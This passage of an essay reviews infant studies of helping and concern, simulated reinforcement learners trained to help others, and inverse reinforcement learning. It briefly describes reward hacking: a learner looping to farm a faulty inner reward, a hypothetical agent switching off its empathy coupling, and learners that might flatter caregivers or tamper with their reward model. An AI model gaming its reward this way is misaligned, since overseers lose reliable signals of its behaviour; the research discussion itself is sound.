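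*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* soon offered another explanation. Babies may like bouncing, and the climber bounced when it got to the top, which happened only when the helper was there. This is in effect an associationist account, in which the baby connects the helper with something pleasant and needs no idea of helping. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, answered with experiments that tested the two explanations against each other, and concluded that it mattered whether the climber was looking towards the top of the hill. Without that look, a baby has little reason to think the climber is trying to get there.

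Other laboratories then had trouble reproducing the effect. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice and failed to replicate a related study in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped another puppet open a box. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, but exactly half of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

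The largest test came from ManyBabies, a collaboration in which many laboratories run the same experiment. It tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents and kept the results of 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* reports that 49.34% preferred the helper, about what would be expected by chance. In a comparison version, in which the characters pushed an object with no apparent aims, 55.85% chose the one that pushed upwards. The researchers concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later or does not exist.

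The larger study had to exclude more than four in ten of the babies tested, which is a lot, but its sample was still about twenty times the size of the original study's. Where the two studies disagree about this puppet show, the larger one deserves more weight.

It does not settle whether babies prefer helpers in other situations. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed babies a video in which a bear lost its ball, and one rabbit gave it back while another ran off with it. Of 24 eleven-month-olds watching at home, 22 then looked longer at the helpful rabbit, for about ten seconds on average against six and a half for the other. But the babies only looked at the rabbits and did not choose between them. When one of the rabbits acted out of character once in five turns, the preference became unreliable in one experiment and disappeared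 in another. Woo and colleagues say that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, still find a robust preference overall, but the main one they cite dates from 2018, well before the ManyBabies results.

Even a robust preference would show only whom babies like. A baby has good reason to like someone who returns lost balls, since she may lose one herself. Concern for the bear would require wanting the bear to get its ball back. So the evidence from toddlers is more relevant to Nora than the puppet studies are, and it does not depend on those studies being right.

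### Encouragement, games and explanations

Parents may give infants more chances to learn to help than some people claim. For example, they hold out a hand for a spoon, ask "Can you give it to Mummy?" and cheer when the baby lets go of it. The psychologist Audun Dahl and his colleagues tested whether such encouragement makes infants help more. With one group, they pointed out that someone had dropped something, asked whether the child wanted to help, and praised any help. They gave the other group no encouragement. Science News' *How to help your toddler be helpful (with caveats)* reports that, between twelve and fifteen months, the encouraged infants helped twice as often as the others and continued to help more in several later trials without encouragement. Encouragement had no effect on infants between fifteen and eighteen months.

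Because this was an experiment, we can be fairly confident that the encouragement caused the extra help, but it is less clear what the infants learned. They may have become more willing to help, or they may already have wanted to help and learned either how to do it or that the adult would welcome it. The lack of any effect on older infants fits the second possibility, because most children that age already know how to hand someone a pen. Mothers also seem to praise older children less for helping, perhaps because they have come to expect it. *Scaffolding the emergence of infant helping* (2021) acknowledges that the importance of such early guidance is still disputed.

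Parents give this guidance differently in different places. Durham University's *Babies learning to help in Uganda and the UK* (2026) describes a study of 273 infants and their mothers in Britain and in rural and urban Uganda. The researchers watched whether infants helped without instructions, and how mothers got them to do simple jobs such as putting things away. Columbia Gorge News reports that Ugandan mothers more often gave firm orders, such as to put the pen in the box at once, while British mothers more often asked politely, explained and offered choices. The researchers conclude that parental guidance is key to how helping develops. Buryn-Weitzel, Marshall and Holden (2025), in *Maternal Socialisation and Infant Helping in Uganda and the UK*, also followed 43 infants in and around York and 39 in the Masindi District of Uganda.

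Studies like these show how much upbringing varies, which is useful because much of the other evidence comes from a few rich countries. But nobody assigned the mothers a style at random. A mother whose baby already hands things over has less need to insist, so the baby's behaviour may shape the mother's as well as being shaped by it.

Before a helping study begins, the experimenter often plays with the child for a few minutes to put the child at ease. Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and Carol Dweck (2014) suspected that experimenters were unintentionally teaching children something during this play. They had an adult play with some one- and two-year-olds by taking turns, rolling a ball back and forth, for example. With others, the adult was just as friendly but played alongside the child with a separate set of toys. When the adult later needed something out of reach, the children who had taken turns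 helped much more often. In a second experiment, taking turns with one adult also made toddlers more helpful toward a different adult.

So a toddler's willingness to help a stranger depends partly on what has just happened between her and other people. This counts against the view that such help is a fixed inborn trait, but it doesn't show that a few minutes of play created the concern. More probably, the children learned from the game that these people do things for one another. That resembles Mill's view that cooperation makes us feel, for a time, that other people's interests are our own. In the experiment, the effect outlasted the game and extended to someone who hadn't played.

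The best-known research on how parents teach older children to care about others looks at how parents respond to wrongdoing. The psychologist Martin Hoffman compared the use of force, threats or the loss of privileges with explaining how the child's act has affected someone else, which he called *induction*. In a 1967 study with Herbert Saltzstein, he found that middle-class seventh-graders whose mothers often used induction tended to feel more guilt over wrongdoing and to be more considerate, while those whose mothers relied on the other methods tended to show less of both. The pattern was much weaker for fathers and for working-class families.

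Suppose Nora snatches the train and the boy cries. If her father sends her to her room, she will probably think about her father and her room. If he says, "He's crying because you took it. He was in the middle of playing", she has to think about the boy. Hoffman thought that the child already feels some distress at the crying, and that the explanation turns this distress into guilt by showing her that she made the boy cry. Mill had said nearly the same in 1869, writing that sympathy becomes moral feeling once we connect another person's pain with our own act. Hoffman also thought that some pressure is necessary, since a child who isn't listening can't learn from an explanation, but that too much pressure makes her afraid or angry.

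Parents may explain more to considerate children because those children are easier to reason with. Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and her colleagues gathered more direct evidence by training sixteen mothers to record what happened whenever their toddlers saw or caused someone's distress. Children whose mothers explained the harm with feeling more often tried to comfort people or make amends. This makes Hoffman's theory more plausible, but the sample was very small and the mothers were reporting on their own children. If the theory is correct, explanation works by directing sympathy that the child already has, so it would do little for a child who felt nothing when someone cried.

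### What a reward does to a willing helper

Warneken and Tomasello's 2008 study applied a removal test to toddlers. An adult at a desk kept dropping things, such as a marker or a ball of paper, and straining to reach them. When a child handed one back, the adult's response depended on the child's group. The first group got a toy cube, which they could drop into a machine to make a jingling sound, and heard "For this, you get a cube". The second group got thanks and praise. With the third group, the adult took the object and carried on without a word.

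Once a child had helped five times, the adult stopped giving cubes or praise. The adult went on dropping things in nine further trials, but a musical toy with lights was now at the other end of the room, and the child usually had to leave it to help. Thirty-six German children of about twenty months, twelve in each group, reached this stage. Those who had earned cubes now helped in 53% of the trials, compared with 81% for those who had received praise and 89% for those who had received nothing. The difference between the praise and no-response groups could easily have been due to chance, but the lower rate in the cube group was unlikely to be.

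The researchers took this as a case of the *overjustification effect*, in which a reward weakens an existing interest. In the classic demonstration, from 1973, children between three and five who liked drawing later chose to draw less if they had drawn to get a promised reward. *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016) points out that unexpected rewards did not have this effect. So a reward weakens a child's interest in an activity only if the child comes to see the activity as a way of getting the reward.

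A simpler explanation of the toddlers' behaviour is disappointment at not getting a cube they had come to expect. The children in the praise group carried on helping after the praise stopped, but perhaps a jingling cube is harder to give up than praise. The 2016 study tested whether children were retaliating against their partner for ending the rewards. Its three-year-olds had to give up some of their own things to make a division equal. Again, the children shared less after material rewards than after praise or no reward, and the researchers found that they were not just retaliating. That experiment matters more for Nora, since sharing required a real sacrifice.

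An earlier study had found that rewards reduced later helping in schoolchildren between six and twelve. *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (2024), a small Spanish-language replication with four-year-olds, reports that none of the rewarded children stopped helping. This conflicts with the original study less than it seems to, because only two of the toddlers in that study stopped altogether. Both were from the group that had received cubes, and the rest of that group helped less often. Rewards seem to weaken the motive to help without destroying it. However, twelve children per group is too few to estimate the size of the effect, and the original study did not follow the toddlers over the next days to see whether it lasted.

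The effects of praise are more complicated than these results suggest, because they can depend on whether an adult praises a child's act or character. Joan Grusec and Erica Redler (1980) had children give away some of their winnings in a game, then told some that it was a nice thing to have done and others that they must be the kind of people who like to help. Among eight-year-olds, those praised for their character were more generous later, including in different situations. The kind of praise made little difference to five-year-olds, perhaps because they do not yet think of themselves as having a lasting character. Even if the eight-year-olds only wanted to keep a flattering picture of themselves, as an egoist can say, the adult had given them a reason to help that didn't depend on an adult being there.

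A reward can therefore displace concern when a child would have helped anyway and comes to treat helping as a way to get something she wants. Praise that welcomes her help doesn't seem to have this effect, and encouragement can increase helping among infants who have only just begun to help. If Nora was like most of the toddlers in these studies, she already had some willingness to help before her parents praised her. Their emphasis on sharing may have taught her to be generous even when it meant giving something up, but it may also have taught her, at four, to look for praise when she shared.

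There is much less evidence that reward can build concern in a child who has none. Warneken and Tomasello allow that rewards might be useful when a child has little inclination to help, but their experiment could not show this, since only children who had already helped five times continued to the second part. Eight others would not leave their parents, and five were comfortable moving around the room but never helped. Those five would have been the most interesting children to reward, but a child got a cube only by helping, so none of them received one.

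## Simulated learners trained to help others

Unlike an experimenter who works with toddlers, a programmer can build a simulated learner that has no wish to help and see whether reward gives it one. The programmer specifies everything the learner finds rewarding at the start, which rules out inborn sympathy, and can also remove a reward completely or repeat the same training ten times. The programmer therefore knows what the learner started with, which Bain and Darwin could only guess at in people. As Turner argued, though, knowing what rewards a learner is not enough to know what it has come to aim at.

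### A caregiver who leaves

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built a very simple version of Nora's story in *Value Internalization*. Their learner moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square, all randomly placed. Each move forward carries a small penalty, but turning does not. A caregiver rewards the learner whenever it reaches the green square. After 6,000 rounds, the caregiver leaves for good.

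At each step the learner receives

*U* = *R*ₑ + *P*·*R*ₛ + (1 − *P*)·*R*ᵢ

*U* is utility, the quantity that training increases over time. *R*ₑ is the reward from the environment, which here is only a penalty for moving. *R*ₛ is the social reward that the caregiver gives. *P* is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is away, so the social reward counts only when she is present. *R*ᵢ is an inner reward that counts only when she is away. It comes from a model that the learner has trained on the caregiver's past rewards to predict what she would give. An ordinary learner has no such model, so its utility lacks the last term.

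Suppose the green square is four moves ahead. Each move carries a penalty of 0.045, for a total of 0.18, and the caregiver gives a reward of 0.4 for the trip. While she is there, the trip is worth 0.4 − 0.18 = +0.22, ignoring a slight discount on later rewards. After she leaves, the trip is worth −0.18 to an ordinary learner, so it does better by staying where it is. If the inner model correctly predicts the 0.4 reward, the trip is worth +0.22 again.

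The learners behaved as expected from these sums. The ordinary learner soon stopped going to the green square, while the learner with an inner model kept going there as reliably as one whose caregiver had stayed. The inner model also let learners keep improving without the caregiver when they moved from grids with one obstacle to unfamiliar grids with five. They did better than learners whose training had stopped when she left, and about as well as learners that still received her rewards.

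This removal test is informative because the learner keeps learning after the caregiver is gone and so could unlearn what she taught it.

In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's next experiment, a boulder blocks another character's way to its goal, and the learner can move the boulder. The caregiver rewards the learner only when the other character reaches that goal. After the caregiver leaves at 2,400 rounds, the ordinary learner again stops helping, while the one with an inner model continues, even in new layouts. So a learner that started with no direct reward for anyone else's success can keep helping after all outside rewards end.

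However, the learner finds the caregiver's approval rewarding from the start. Darwin thought people care about praise only because they already have some sympathy, but the simulation assumes the love of praise without explaining it. The learner also has a built-in tendency to treat its prediction of approval as a reward. The inner model is not retrained after the caregiver has gone, so it cannot fade as Mill thought his own trained feelings had.

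The caregiver also makes the lesson unusually clear by rewarding the learner when the other character succeeds, whereas Nora's parents praise her for handing over a toy. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that it might be more natural to reward the learner as soon as it moves the boulder. But unless the learner could work out what the caregiver meant, it would learn that moving boulders was the goal, and it might then move boulders that were in nobody's way. A child praised only for sharing similarly has to work out what sharing is for.

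The inner model can also be wrong, which can lead the learner to hack its own reward. When the researchers trained the model on one-twelfth of the usual data in the solitary task, the learner collected more and more inner reward after the caregiver left but reached the green square less often. In one example it went round in loops because the faulty model rewarded looping.

### Whether this learner wants the other to succeed

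The inner reward resembles the peace of mind that Lincoln said he got from saving the piglets. Without this reward, the learner would be an ordinary one and would stop helping. Its helping therefore depends on a reward to itself, though it may not be aiming at that reward.

In Garson's terms, the learner is closer to a reinforcement hedonist than to an inferential hedonist, who helps because she expects pleasure. The learner's policy takes in the layout and produces a move, and it can do this without representing the inner reward as something to gain. If the learner has desires at all, they could be for the other character to arrive. The loops do not rule this out, since they show only that training reinforces whatever behavior produces the inner reward.

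If a third character moved the boulder, an accurate inner model would still predict a reward when the blocked character arrived. The learner would do at least as well as if it had helped, and would save itself the walk. In this respect, its reward depends on the other character's success rather than on who helps.

A harder test would add a square that gave the learner the full inner reward while the other character stayed stuck. A learner that stepped on it often enough would come to prefer it to a longer walk to the boulder. But a learner that had never stepped on it might walk past, because nothing would have trained it to go there. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner ran neither test, and the result of the second would depend partly on what the learner had happened to try.

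The philosopher Nick Bostrom had discussed giving machines a humanlike upbringing ten years earlier, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He called the human process *associative value accretion*. People start with some simple preferences and with dispositions that lead them to acquire many of their adult values through experience. Bostrom thought copying this process closely was unpromising because evolution had fitted those dispositions to human brains, but he left open whether an artificial substitute could work. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's inner model is a small substitute of this kind, though it has acquired only the one value its caregiver rewarded.

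### Making another's need one's own

A programmer can make another's welfare count from the start, without the upbringing, but something must still connect the learner's training to that welfare. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) proves that if a learner's reward and inputs do not depend on what counts as harm to someone else, its training will be exactly the same whichever outcomes are harmful. In a simulation, reversing every harm label left the training bit-for-bit identical. The theorem is almost obvious, and Balogh notes that it does not rule out care arising from richer training. But it means that a learner needs some signal that varies with the other's good, such as a caregiver's approval or the other's thanks.

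In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) trained simulated animals using the animals' own bodily needs. Their simplest simulation imitates an experiment in which one monkey has food and another is behind a mesh. Each simulated animal has either high or low energy. At each step, high energy has a one-in-ten chance of dropping to low, where it stays until the animal gets food. The animal with the food can eat it or pass it to its partner, which cannot act.

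An animal's *drive* measures how far its body is from the state it needs, and its reward is the amount by which its drive falls. Drive is about 0.05 at high energy and 3.0 at low energy, so recovering is worth about 2.9. In some runs, Yoshida and Man coupled the animal's drive to its partner's:

*D* = *D*(possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(partner)

Suppose the animal with the food is well fed and its partner is starving. Passing the food lowers the partner's drive by 2.9, and half of that, about 1.5, counts as the first animal's own reward. Passing also carries a one-in-ten risk that the first animal loses its energy, which reduces its reward by about 0.3 on average. It therefore does better by passing, even if it looks only one step ahead. If both are starving, eating gives it a reward of 2.9 and passing gives it 1.5, so it does better by eating first. An uncoupled animal runs the same risk when it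 passes food but gets no reward for doing so.

The animals learned to share only when the researchers coupled them. Letting the animal with the food observe its partner's energy made little difference by itself, but a coupled animal that could also observe its partner's energy passed food mainly when the partner needed it. In a larger world where both animals could move, a coupled animal fetched food for a partner that was too low on energy to walk.

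Yoshida and Man also made the partner's energy harder to read. Each animal displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The possessor learned how its own expressions corresponded to its own energy, then used this to interpret its partner's expressions. This worked because the two animals had the same bodies and expressed their energy in the same way. James Mill had explained sympathy similarly, saying that our idea of another's pain is an idea of pain we have felt ourselves.

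The reward is the fall in the combined drive, so coupling adds half of the partner's reward to the possessor's own. A programmer who wanted to reward the animal directly for its partner's recovery could write the same formula. Without coupling, the partner's recovery doesn't change the reward, so we should expect that observing the partner is not enough. The result therefore doesn't show that knowing about someone's suffering moves us only if we suffer too. People might be moved by what they know in some way that the simulation leaves out.

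Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the food-sharing world with a hand-written program, which makes each choice easier to follow. The program forecasts its own future internal states and picks the action with the best forecast. In the default situation, it switches from eating the food to passing it when its partner's distress counts about 0.91 times as much as its own. Cutting the coupling, or giving the program a false reading of its partner's energy, stopped it from helping.

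Sanyal argues that this differs from a reward for helping, because the partner's distress affects the choice only by disturbing the program's own internal state. The difference is small, since one part of the score is the sum of the two distresses. But the program chooses by forecasting its own state, which makes it about as close to an inferential hedonist as a program without beliefs or pleasures could be. Sanyal does not claim that the program has empathy or is altruistic. In a second world, where the program had to carry the food down a corridor, none of the coupling strengths Sanyal tried saved the partner when energy use was medium or high.

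Batson let students stop watching Elaine, but neither study gave the helper a similarly easy way out. If Sanyal's program could switch off its coupling, could forecast the result, and would lose less that way than by giving up its food, it would score higher by switching the coupling off. Adding that option would be easy, and testing the program with it would reveal more about its motive than observing another rescue.

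### What counts as the other's good

A helper does not always know what another agent wants. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) rewarded a helper for giving another agent more choice. Their simplest measure of choice is the number of different situations the other agent could reach within a certain number of steps. Most goals are easier to reach when more options are open, so the helper can be useful without knowing the goal.

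In one of their worlds, a door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. The helper learned to stand there, which let the other agent through to an apple. In a foraging game where two agents had to approach an apple together, the helper did about as well as one that received the same reward as its partner. In a game of tag, three such helpers protected the other agent from its pursuers better than helpers that shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this was because rewarding choice gave the helpers continual feedback, whereas the shared reward gave them little information until a pursuer caught the agent.

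But choice is only a stand-in for what someone wants. When the apple was at the end of a dead-end passage, a helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because the other agent would have had fewer options inside. Nora would make the same mistake if she kept the boy out of a cupboard to preserve his freedom when his train was in it. Looking further ahead solved the problem in this simulated world, but it may not help someone who would gladly give up many options for one thing, as people do when they marry.

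Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, trained a simulated learner to judge another's good from its own experience. Its world is based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The task itself rewards the learner only for reaching a goal quickly. The learner can smash vats, and if it enters one, it is stuck for the rest of the round. As it explores, it estimates how good each situation would be under many invented goals with random rewards. It then uses these estimates to value the other person's situation as if it were there itself, and receives an extra reward for actions that improve that person's situation.

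A learner may rescue someone only because doing so is convenient. When smashing the occupied vat opened a shortcut, a learner with no extra reward rescued the person in almost 99% of rounds. When the vat stood off to the side, the same kind of learner never rescued the person, but adding the empathy reward raised the rate to 99.8%. Moving the vat separated concern from convenience, much as Batson's easy exit separated concern from distress. The full design also penalises irreversible damage, because without that penalty, learners smashed empty vats too.

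I expect a vat to score badly under almost any goal, since a learner stuck inside it can do nothing else. If so, this design favors much the same freedom as Franzmeyer's. It also relies on the assumption that what is bad for the learner is bad for everyone, so a learner that had nearly drowned might harm a goldfish by "rescuing" it from its bowl.

*We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (Hewson, 2024) makes the same assumption explicitly. It defines kindness as a motivation to maximise someone else's reward, and proposes a way to train this into a language model. The model writes a reply and then the other person's next message. It then swaps the names and trains on the reward the other person would have received, estimated with the model's own reward functions. Hewson reports no experiments and admits that people's reward functions often differ from the model's. The person might also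 want the model to be unkind to someone else. *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (Hewson, 2024) addresses this second problem by including the rewards of everyone the system knows about, and proposes teaching the system to understand other minds first.

*Artificial Empathy* (2026) also starts from the idea that we understand others by simulating them with our own decision-making. It criticises a related method that makes a model's internal representations of itself and of others more alike, because the method relies on intuition and on correctly identifying those representations. Making them more alike would not by itself correct a mistake about what the other wants.

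### When something else pays better

A learner with some regard for others may still harm them for a large enough reward. In Balogh's world, people get thirsty, and the learner can bring them water or carry on with its own task. Bringing water earns thanks, which count as a reward of 3. Suppose Balogh also subtracts a penalty of 10 for letting someone go thirsty. The learner then does better by ignoring a thirsty person whenever the reward for its own task is more than 13. A penalty of 1,000 raises that threshold only to 1,003. If the task's rewards have a known upper limit, a large enough penalty will work, but no fixed penalty works for every possible reward.

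Balogh's solution is a veto on unacceptable actions. During an upbringing, a "mother" network teaches a "child" network to judge how acceptable each action is for the people affected, including how it will affect what the child can do for them later. The child may then choose only among acceptable actions, or the least bad ones if none is acceptable, using its own reward to decide between them. After the mother was removed, children with this veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. They also discovered for themselves that they could replace poisoned water before serving it.

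The child's learning also depended on how the mother intervened during its upbringing. It learned when a harmful choice ended its turn and it lost the chance to collect more reward, but not when she merely corrected its mistakes and it went on collecting reward.

The veto works much as Mackintosh thought conscience did, by coming between every other motive and the act. But the child did not have to learn what harm is, because Balogh fixed a list of harms beforehand and the mother only applied it. The veto also does not give the child a wish for anyone to be well. The child resembles someone who keeps a rule about thirsty people whatever she must give up to do so, but who might otherwise be indifferent to them.

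### Cooperation between learners that seek only their own reward

Some simulated learners help each other even though none of their reward depends on how well others do. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out mathematically when this happens. In their basic game, each of two learners can give up some reward, *c*, to give the other a larger benefit, *b*. If they play only once, each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. Learners that explore too little may keep cooperating for a while, but only because they have misjudged the reward for refusing.

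Repeated meetings can make cooperation pay. Suppose both learners cooperate after a round in which they did the same thing, and refuse after a round in which they did different things. Let the cost be 1 and the benefit 3. If both cooperate, each gets 2 now and 2 in the next round. If one refuses, it gets 3 now, then both refuse and it gets 0, and after that they cooperate again. Let *γ* be the weight a learner gives to the next round compared with this one. Cooperating is better when 2 + 2*γ* is more than 3, so *γ* must be more than ½. The general condition is

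*γ* > *c*/(*b* − *c*)

In simulations, learners that started by refusing reliably found their way to this strategy if they gave the future enough weight.

When learners keep meeting new partners, reputation can also sustain cooperation. In the simplest case, cooperation with partners of good standing is stable only if *γq* is more than *c*/*b*, where *q* is the chance that a learner can see its partner's reputation. With the same *c*/*b* and a *γ* of 0.9, learners must see their partner's reputation more than about 37% of the time.

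Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. In one game, members contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied and shared equally. The multiplier is *r*(A) in good times and *r*(B) after refusals to contribute have degraded the environment. Everyone keeps contributing only if the group is smaller than *r*(A) + *γ*(*r*(A) − *r*(B)). If the multipliers are 3 and 1.5 and *γ* is 0.9, the limit is 4.35, so cooperation can last in a group of four but not in a group of five.

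*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) likewise leaves agents' rewards unchanged and does not let agents choose their partners. It tries to produce cooperation by having each agent model its opponent.

We can tell without an experiment that Geng's learners would stop cooperating if the incentive were removed, because the conditions for cooperation fail when learners give no weight to the future or can never see a partner's reputation. Their helpfulness is instrumental, so it gives them no reason to help anyone who cannot reciprocate, such as the monkey behind the mesh. This fits Mill's view that people who live among equals must consider one another's interests, but he thought cooperation could also make those interests feel like our own. To test that, someone could give these learners an inner model like Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's, train it while cooperation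 is rewarded, and then remove the reward.

### What small worlds leave out

These simulations show that certain rewards are enough to produce helping. They cannot show that Nora came to help in the same way, because a child with some inborn sympathy and a learner with none might end up doing the same thing with a boulder. For the same reason, Gay's story of the miser could not show that benevolence comes from association.

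The simulated worlds also give learners very few ways to go wrong. Tong and colleagues call their own environment insufficiently complex, and the partners in Sanyal's study only wait for food. None of the helpers can flatter a caregiver, persuade a hungry partner to look content or tamper with the model that supplies its inner reward. The reward-hacking loops appeared even in a world of twenty-five squares. A more capable learner might find these other options, and its behaviour on a small grid is poor evidence of what it would then do.

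Most importantly, the programmer has usually decided in advance what is good for the other. The caregiver rewards one character when another reaches a marked square, and the hungry monkey needs only food. Franzmeyer's helper comes closest to doing without this information, but it blocked the way to the apple when it did not look far enough ahead. People's goals are rarely specified in advance, so a machine that is to help them must first find out what they want.

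## Inferring human values from observed behaviour

A machine could work out what people want by watching what they do, instead of relying on a programmer to decide what is good for them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* does this by looking for a reward that would make a person's observed behaviour sensible. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it.

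The method can work well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. Inferring why people chose their routes makes it possible to predict whether they will use a new bridge, which a machine that only copied those routes could not do.

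### Two donors who behave alike

Anna and Ben can each give £10 to a hungry stranger. Anna wants him to eat, and she values his getting the money at 15. Ben wants praise, which he values at 15. The gift costs each of them 10. The table shows what each gains or loses by giving.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Friends watch and praise the gift | +5 | +5 |
| Nobody will ever know | +5 | −10 |
| Friends praise the gift, but the donor knows the money won't arrive | −10 | +5 |

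Suppose two people can each give money to a stranger, and a machine observes them only when their friends are present. Both give £10 every time, so the machine can't tell whether either of them cares about the stranger, however long it watches.

We can work out how much a private gift would tell it. Suppose the machine meets a new donor who is equally likely to be like Anna or like Ben. People are not perfectly consistent, so it assumes *Boltzmann rationality*, a common model in which people choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones. If keeping the money is worth 0 and giving it is worth *v*, the chance that the donor gives is

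exp(*βv*) / (1 + exp(*βv*))

where *β* measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. If *β* is 0.4, both kinds of donor give 88% of the time in public, so a thousand public gifts leave the machine where it started. In private, a donor like Anna still gives 88% of the time, but one like Ben gives only about 2% of the time. A single private gift therefore raises the probability that the donor is like Anna from 50% to 98%. If *β* is only 0.1, the same gift raises it to just 70%, because the machine now thinks that Ben might easily have given by mistake.

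A machine that adopted Anna's reward would also give in private, while one that adopted Ben's would keep the money. A machine that only copied their actions would have no example of private giving to copy, so its behaviour would depend on how it generalised.

Even a private gift may still be self-interested, since the donor might give for his own peace of mind. Lincoln said he saved the piglets for that reason.

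### How many rewards fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the formal problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They described the set of rewards that would make a given pattern of behaviour optimal, and found that it is large. It includes a reward of zero for everything, since all behaviour is then equally good. They suggested choosing a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the zero reward, but it doesn't distinguish Anna's reward from Ben's, since giving in public beats keeping the money by 5 for both of them.

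Some of the other rewards are less obvious. Take any reward *r* and assign each situation an arbitrary bonus *h*. Then define a new reward:

*r*′ = *r* + *γh*(next situation) − *h*(present situation)

Here *γ* is the weight on the next step relative to the current one. The agent collects a bonus for each situation it enters and gives it back when it leaves. Over a long enough run, all the bonuses cancel except the one for the starting situation, which the agent cannot change. The best behaviour is therefore the same under *r* and *r*′. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem that, in a known environment, expert behaviour identifies a reward only up to a change of this kind.

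This ambiguity can matter when the environment changes. Suppose Anna puts her £10 in a collection box that always reaches the stranger. A reward for putting money in the box and a reward for the stranger getting it explain her behaviour equally well. If someone then starts stealing the money from the box every night, a machine with the first reward will keep filling the box, but one with the second will look for another way to get money to the stranger. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that under the standard models of behaviour the ambiguity does no harm as long as the machine uses the reward in the environment where it was learned. They also show that the reward is not guaranteed to work elsewhere.

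The obvious remedy is to watch people in more than one environment. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that, for one standard model of noisy choice, a machine can recover the reward if it sees the same person act in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of concern for the future. Rawat and Rust add that this recovers the reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect choices. Sometimes the machine doesn't need the exact reward. If the gift cost only £5, Anna and Ben would both still give in public, and we could predict this without knowing their motives.

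### Telling values from mistakes

All these results assume that we know how people turn what they want into action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They model a person as a reward, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which represents how she acts on it, including her errors. They prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner.

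Nora gives the boy her train. She may want him to be happy and be fairly good at getting what she wants. Or she may want him to be miserable but plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would achieve it. She might also want nothing and follow a fixed script, or want at every moment to do exactly what she is doing. Each of these explanations can predict everything she will ever do, whether or not anyone is watching, so no removal test can tell them apart.

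We can't dismiss the strange explanations as too complicated, as we normally would. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complicated an explanation is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both Nora's reward and her planner adds only a few characters to the program, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether she wants the boy to be happy or miserable. The script is among the simplest explanations, because it describes her behaviour and nothing else.

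A sensible explanation also has to specify Nora's errors, which may take a lot of detail because people's errors are oddly specific. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their case for the complexity of sensible explanations is mostly qualitative. But their point about reversal doesn't depend on that case, and a machine that inferred the reverse of Nora's values would try to make the boy miserable because it took that to be what she wanted.

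Nobody who knows Nora would believe that she is a hopelessly incompetent sadist. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. They attribute this agreement to shared assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that observation alone can't supply them. So we may well know what Nora wants, but a machine would need some of our assumptions, as well as a record of her behaviour, to know it too.

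### Better models and richer evidence

One reply is to build those assumptions into the model. If a man never goes to the dentist, he may not care about his teeth, or he may care but give the future too little weight. Psychologists have evidence that people systematically put too much weight on the present, and some researchers have included this in their models. Others have modelled people's attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, which found that a wrong model of behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward and that a more accurate model reduces them.

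But the model may have to be very accurate. Skalse and Abate prove that even a mild error about how much someone discounts the future, or about how their actions affect the world, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that, under one popular model, some reward can explain any behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen. A wrong model can therefore still produce a definite answer, with no warning that it may differ from the person's own reward.

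People may also still be finding out what they like. Someone new to films might watch a western, a musical and two comedies before discovering that she prefers thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from watching her learn. An observer who knows only that her average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero can do nearly as well as she does by predicting that her latest choice is the best one. But no method can reliably tell how much she prefers thrillers to comedies, because she could end up watching only thrillers whether she likes them a little more or a lot more.

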